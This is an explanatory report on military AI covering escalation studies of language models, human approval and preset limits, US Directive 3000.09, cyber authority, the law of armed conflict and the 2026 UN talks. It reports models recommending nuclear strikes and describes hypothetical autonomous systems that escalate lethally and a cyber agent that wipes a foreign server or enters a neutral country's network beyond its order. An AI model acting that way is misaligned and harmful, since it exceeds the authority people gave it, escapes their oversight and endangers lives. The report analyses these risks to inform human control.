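League and Dawson ran an experiment similar to Payne's, with two nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they avoided war. They avoided it again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their design differed from Payne's in both the players' goals and their freedom to describe their own moves, so they can't say which difference mattered.

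An order to win at a river crossing is also an explicit goal, so a force that gives its agents such orders can take little reassurance from the result.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect that language models escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less is available on how to end a war or accept defeat. They also object to treating games between language models as evidence about people, since these games show only how language models behave. That objection doesn't weaken the studies as tests of software that armed forces might use.

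Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival without risk. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Four models recommended a launch in at least 83 percent of runs, whatever the scenario or language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure from 40 to 93 percent.

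The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. The study, by CSIS and Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat and a nuclear attack. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of the answers were nuclear, but nearly all of these were threats. No model chose a nuclear attack more than 1.9 percent of the time.

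Payne's figure of 95 percent is higher partly because his players had many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game included about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models, the goals and a game in which each side reacts to the other.

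These studies can show that a model tends to use force under certain conditions, and testers can use them to compare models before a military buys one. They can't give the probability that an AI system would start a war. They also don't show that the tendency is permanent, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes by users substantially reduced it.

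### Two fast systems react to each other

Two automated systems can escalate a conflict even if neither tends to be aggressive. In a hypothetical case, two countries, North and South, fly surveillance drones on either side of a disputed line at sea. Each country has software that is allowed to defend its forces without asking permission.

| Time | What happens | What people know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Wind pushes one of North's drones across the line | Nothing |
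| 5 s | South's system jams the drone, which also cuts off two drones on North's side | Nothing |
| 15 s | North's system treats the loss of three drones as an attack and aims a missile-guidance radar at the jammer | Nothing |
| 25 s | South's system reads the radar signal as preparation to fire and sends an attack drone | Duty officers see the first alert |
| 70 s | The attack drone destroys the radar and kills four of its crew | Duty officers are still reading about the jamming |
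| 80 s | North's system fires two missiles at the attack drone's launch site | Duty officers learn of the deaths |
| 5 min | Both systems are selecting more targets | North's president hears that South has killed four soldiers, and South's president hears that North has fired missiles |

Each system stayed within limits its commander could defend. Neither president has heard about the wind, and both now have to explain to their public why they should not retaliate.

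A small error can cause such a spiral. Suppose each system replies with 90 percent of the force it believes it has met. After 20 replies, the force falls to 0.9^20, or 12 percent of its starting level. But if each system overestimates the other's force by 30 percent, each reply is 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times as strong as the last, and after 20 replies the force is 23 times its starting level. At ten seconds per reply, this takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Real systems don't reply in exact proportion, but misperception can also make them escalate.

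Now suppose South requires an officer's approval for any action that could kill someone. Its system still jams the drone by itself, but at 25 seconds it has to stop and show her the radar signal. She can see that the radar hasn't fired, look up the wind and call her counterpart in North. If each of her replies takes five minutes instead of ten seconds, South's ten replies in the 20-reply exchange take 50 minutes. Her pauses can slow North's system too, because it has nothing new to react to while she decides. They won't hold North back if it was planning to attack anyway.

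In September 1983, a human check of this kind stopped a false alarm. Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Ground radar showed nothing, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The second source of information and his idea of what the Americans might want both helped him more than the extra minutes alone.

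On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. An exchange's automatic rule stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds without a human decision, after which prices steadied and began to recover. A very short pause can therefore be enough to interrupt such a chain of reactions. However, an exchange can impose its rule on every trader, and no one has that power over two armed forces.

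### The risk of a slow defence

An enemy who knows that approving a response takes ten minutes has a reason to plan an attack that takes five. Suppose he would gain as much from a successful attack as he would lose from a failed one, so attacking is worthwhile only if his chance of success is above 50 percent. If the approval delay raises that chance from 30 to 60 percent, the approval rule, which was meant to prevent escalation, makes attacking worthwhile.

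The simulated crises offer some support for this argument. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, its opponents learned to expect restraint, and it lost every game against another model. Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when it is backed by an automated system. But because Payne's rules rewarded the side that used more force, the losses are weak evidence that restraint would fail in a real crisis.

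The argument is much stronger for defence than for retaliation. Interceptors that launch within seconds can make a drone attack fail, usually without killing anyone. Retaliation rarely has to be that fast. If a force has spread out its aircraft, protected its missiles and set up a second headquarters, it can survive the first attack and respond an hour later, so the enemy gains little by being quick.

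But software can't always tell defence from attack. South's system classified striking the radar as self-defence, and the air base's system in the earlier example could classify wiping an intruder's server in another country the same way. A commander can draw a clearer line based on where the effect occurs. The system might act alone against uncrewed objects on its own side of the border and in its own networks, but need approval for anything that damages the other side's territory, people or computers.

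### The same tendency on an option list

Requiring a commander's approval interrupts escalation, but it doesn't remove a model's bias toward force. If the model that would have launched the attack writes the options instead, the commander chooses among plans with the same bias. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that leaders might carry out such advice with little deliberation, in which case the model's recommendations would in practice determine the action.

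Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which resemble the list of options a commander would choose from, except that the model made the choice. One model, GLM-4.7, chose a nuclear threat in 22 percent of its answers on escalation. If a staff asked it for three recommendations, and each independently had that chance of being a nuclear threat, at least one would be a nuclear threat about 53 percent of the time. The researchers worry that tools that suggest such threats so readily could make them seem normal. They had no human answers for comparison, so the figures don't show whether officers would suggest nuclear threats less often.

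The models can also give different advice when asked the same question. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent some runs chose a nuclear option while others did not. A commander who sees one run would not know that the next might recommend something much milder. The models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). The gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but it could mislead a staff that uses one model both to plan its own moves and to predict the enemy's.

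People can resist this influence, as the Army strategists did when they rejected Donovan's aggressive first recommendation. But they may not notice that a milder option is missing, and Payne's models never chose a concession. Staff could run the same request several times, put it to a second model and require at least one plan that lowers the level of force. If the software doesn't propose such a plan, an officer has to write one. In the dispute at sea, it might be to stop the jamming, let the drone drift home and telephone North.

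## Who has authority and who answers for the result

In the hypothetical dispute at sea, South's software destroyed a radar and killed four people while the duty officers were still reading about the jamming. South's government would then have to say who had given the software permission to attack and whether anyone should stand trial for the deaths. Who can give that permission depends on each country's own policies, and the American ones are unusually detailed and public. Responsibility for the deaths depends mainly on the law of armed conflict, which is much older than AI.

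### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, one by one or as a particular group. In the supply-road example, an operator who sends six drones against the convoy on her screen is using them semi-autonomously. If she sends them to attack any army truck on the road, they are acting as autonomous weapons, because a type of vehicle doesn't count as a particular group.

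The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build both kinds of AI so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase unexplained when it revised the directive.

The directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike, and much of it sets out how the Pentagon can authorise weapons that attack without this approval. Its most definite rule on their behaviour, which resembles preset limits, is that a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or obtain more input from an operator.

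Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put them into use. Two of them, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before use. Emil Michael, the current Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, has argued that some attacks leave no time for human approval.

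Before development, these officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, that there are plans for testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before use, they check the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. Later software changes require new tests.

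Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against urgent or mass attacks, provided they target equipment
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some jammers

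The interceptors at the air base probably qualify for the second exemption as long as the duty officer can stop them. The drones hunting for army trucks don't qualify for any exemption, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for them in cases of urgent military need.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it doesn't require a review of the agent that wipes the intruder's server. It also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, which probably leaves out most software that only recommends options. CSIS's proposal to treat the software kill chain as a weapon system would close much of that gap. Tan would update the directive's definitions rather than replace them. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

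Outsiders can't tell how strictly the officials interpret "appropriate". When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on any particular weapon.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition even if the human approved nothing in advance.

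The memorandum makes commanders accountable for obligations concerning Americans' privacy, speech and other civil liberties. It doesn't specify who answers for an unlawful strike abroad.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December, no updated text appeared to be public, so outsiders could examine only the 2023 version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret in any case.

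A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to American forces (Gallego, 2026). An enemy who understood this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Among his six questions, Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that result from an AI system's targeting recommendations. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

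The Pentagon has shortened the approval process for counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should review these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to a 28 September memo described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

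The planned Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't settle who approves an attack either. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027. She writes that creating it requires a law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create the command himself and that only its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation.

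### Who may order a cyber operation

Authority over American offensive cyber operations starts with the president. A 2012 directive from President Obama required presidential approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018, President Trump replaced it with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that the memorandum allows the president to delegate well-defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations. How much of that authority military commanders now hold, and under what conditions, is not public. Congress must receive notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours.

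These arrangements delegate authority to officials. An AI agent has none of its own, so everything it does needs to fall within an order that someone was entitled to give. At the air base, the duty officer can presumably let the agent isolate infected computers, because they belong to her own side. The rented server is abroad, and she almost certainly can't order anyone to wipe it. If she switches the agent to automatic and it wipes the server, it has done something she had no authority to order.

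An agent can also exceed a valid order. Suppose the defence secretary approves an operation against one military network, and the agent finds that the easiest way in is through a telephone company in a neutral country. A human operator would probably stop and ask. An agent with no limit on which networks it may enter might continue, and the United States would then have broken into a neutral country's telephone system without any official deciding to. By the time Congress received notice, the agent could have entered several more networks.

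Under option-list approval, the software could label each plan with the official authorised to approve it. The duty officer would then see that she may isolate the computers but needs approval from higher up the chain of command to wipe the server. Preset limits could also work if the authorised official lists the permitted networks and effects, and a program outside the agent enforces the list.

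### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Permission from a superior doesn't make an operation lawful. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by the Dutch officers and scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, explains that much depends on whether the operation is an "attack". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Lawyers generally take this to mean acts that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or damage or destroy objects. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

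Burning out an enemy power controller would meet that definition, while reading a convoy schedule would not. Scrambling the dispatch database is harder to classify, because states disagree about whether data counts as an object and whether loss of function counts as damage.

Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allies that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware chooses and exploits targets without human intervention, disables several military systems and causes severe knock-on effects for civilians. One ally considers this an attack, so it has to verify targets and weigh civilian harm. The other considers it an ordinary military operation and applies only a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design operations to fall just short of an attack, and that AI could then do great harm without the stricter rules applying.

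They don't think AI is the source of most of these problems. The legal terms are abstract, and rules written for physical damage were already hard to apply to cyberspace. AI makes matters worse mainly through speed and scale. Humans usually take part in planning, but their oversight is weaker during target selection, execution and the monitoring of effects. An AI system that learns may also behave differently after lawyers have reviewed it.

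### The law of armed conflict under each arrangement

Once an operation counts as an attack, the same rules apply whether a person or a program takes the last step. The rules do not expressly require a human to approve each strike, but they require judgements that someone has to make at some point.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. When the software offers a list of options, the person approving the attack can compare its label for the target with the camera image. When the software attacks directly, the commander has to know beforehand how well it tells army trucks from civilian ones on the road where it will be used.

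Proportionality, the ban on attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, is harder to apply in advance. An officer who approves a strike on a convoy at 22:40 can weigh the likely civilian deaths against the current military value of destroying it, while one who switches on an automatic system at 18:00 has to guess both. If the convoy turns out to be empty, destroying it brings almost no military advantage, but the software will still use the value the officer entered earlier. The simplest solution is to allow automatic attacks only where the expected civilian harm is close to zero, because there is then little to weigh.

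The law also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and someone must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. An approver with a working camera link can do both. Under direct execution, people may not notice a mistake, so the software has to be able to detect it and break off the attack. If the software can't do this in the conditions where a force uses it, the force will struggle to show that it took all feasible precautions.

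**Command responsibility** makes a commander answerable for crimes by her subordinates if she knew or should have known about them and did nothing to prevent or punish them. It applies poorly to AI because a program can't commit a crime. A commander can still be guilty of a crime herself, for example if she releases a weapon knowing it will hit civilians.

### One unlawful strike

Suppose the village bus on the supply road runs 25 minutes late and reaches the culvert at 22:40, when staff expect the road to be clear. The recognition software labels the bus an army truck. The camera on the drone circling above shows lit windows and passengers, but nobody looks at the picture. A drone hits the bus and kills nine people.

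The wrong label alone doesn't make the strike unlawful, because lawfulness depends on what people knew or could feasibly have found out. Here someone could easily have checked the camera image, so the force failed in its duty to verify the target. The table shows who might have to answer for that failure.

| Who | Under option-list approval | Under direct execution |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | A war crime if she saw that it was a bus; probably only a disciplinary offence if she didn't look | Nobody approved this strike |
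| Commander | Answers for the approver's crime if she knew or should have known and did nothing; faces discipline if she allowed careless reviews | Answers for releasing the system, depending on what she knew about the road and the software |
| Programmer | Criminally liable only in extreme cases, such as knowingly building software to hit civilians | The same, though no approver could have caught the programmer's error |
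| State | Responsible for what its armed forces did | The same |

When an officer chooses from an option list, investigators have her name, the time of her decision and a copy of her screen. That makes it easier to prove a deliberate crime. Carelessness is harder to prosecute, because the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States hasn't joined the court. A military court could still punish the officer for neglecting her duty. But if the camera had failed and her screen showed only the words "army truck", she may have done nothing wrong, and punishing her wouldn't fix the software.

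Under direct execution, the officer who switched on the system never saw the bus. A prosecutor would have to show that switching it on was itself criminal. If the officer had read test results showing that the system often mistook buses for trucks, and she knew that a bus used the road every night, the case would be fairly strong. If the tests had been reassuring and nobody had told her about the bus, the case would be weak. The mistake might then be the fault of a tester, a data supplier and a staff officer, none of whom did enough wrong to be convicted.

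The programmer is an unlikely defendant in either case. He may have written the software years earlier for a different road, and he had no say in where the force used it. Victims might sue his company, but American courts often protect military contractors that followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

A state must make reparation for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty, and it can't avoid this by blaming a program. However, victims rarely have a court that can force the state to pay, and the aftermath of the Minab strike shows that a government may be slow to accept responsibility even when humans approved the strike.

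Having a commander approve an option offered by the AI helps establish responsibility most when the commander knew the option was wrong. It helps much less when the error was in the data, which is probably more common. A force that lets AI act within preset limits can get some of the same benefit by having a named officer sign the limits and record the test results she relied on. Investigators could then ask her why she allowed attacks on trucks along a bus route without requiring a check of the camera feed.

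The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July is an example of people and software sharing the choice of target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation, which found that human operators directed the drone towards a petrol station and that its software then appeared to select the propane tanks. If so, the operators can't blame the software for the attack on the station. A prosecutor would ask why they considered a petrol station a lawful target, and would need to know little about how the drone selected the tanks.

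### Human control or human judgement

Diplomats have argued for years about which phrase should describe the human role. Many campaigners and governments want "meaningful human control". The United States prefers the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which CNAS (2023) calls a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

Supporters of "control" argue that people can't judge whether an attack is lawful if they can't predict what the weapon will hit, and that nobody can fairly answer for an act they couldn't influence. They also object that "appropriate" lets each government decide how much judgement is enough. A government could decide that it is enough for a person to choose the battlefield while the software chooses every target.

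In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American diplomats argued that the wording has to be flexible because the right level of judgement differs between weapons and situations. They also argued that the aim is for the weapon to do what the commander intends, not for a person to control it manually, and that a missile that guides itself may do this better than one steered by a tired operator. On this view, people exercise judgement when they decide where, when and why to use the weapon.

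Both phrases are vague, and "meaningful" has no agreed definition. An officer who approves 300 options in a shift has formal control but little time to use it. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) combines meaningful human control with limits on a system's design and oversight throughout its life, which would reduce reliance on the officer's final approval.

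The two sides would also agree on many specific weapons. Both could accept the base's interceptors, which attack drones in a small area under supervision. They differ most over weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants these weapons banned, while the American directive would permit them after senior review.

Britain uses a third wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, counts three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. In 2022, the British defence ministry ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That policy may be changing. Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, according to the Financial Times, as cited in a single line of 72news.ru's Russian-language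 report *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. This second-hand evidence is thin and doesn't show whether a human would still approve each attack. If so, Britain would be adopting a form of option-list approval; otherwise, the ministry would have to explain what human involvement remained.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026, they agreed on basic elements of a definition. Their review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November with a further compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

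Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

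The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and reminded governments that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Those states could negotiate elsewhere without the consensus rule, but the treaty wouldn't bind the powers that stayed out.

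The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. It defines autonomous weapons much as the American directive does, and using AI only to analyse intelligence doesn't make a weapon autonomous under its definition. A treaty on these lines would constrain direct execution and some uses of preset limits. It probably wouldn't cover software that puts a target on a commander's list, even if she approves everything the software recommends.
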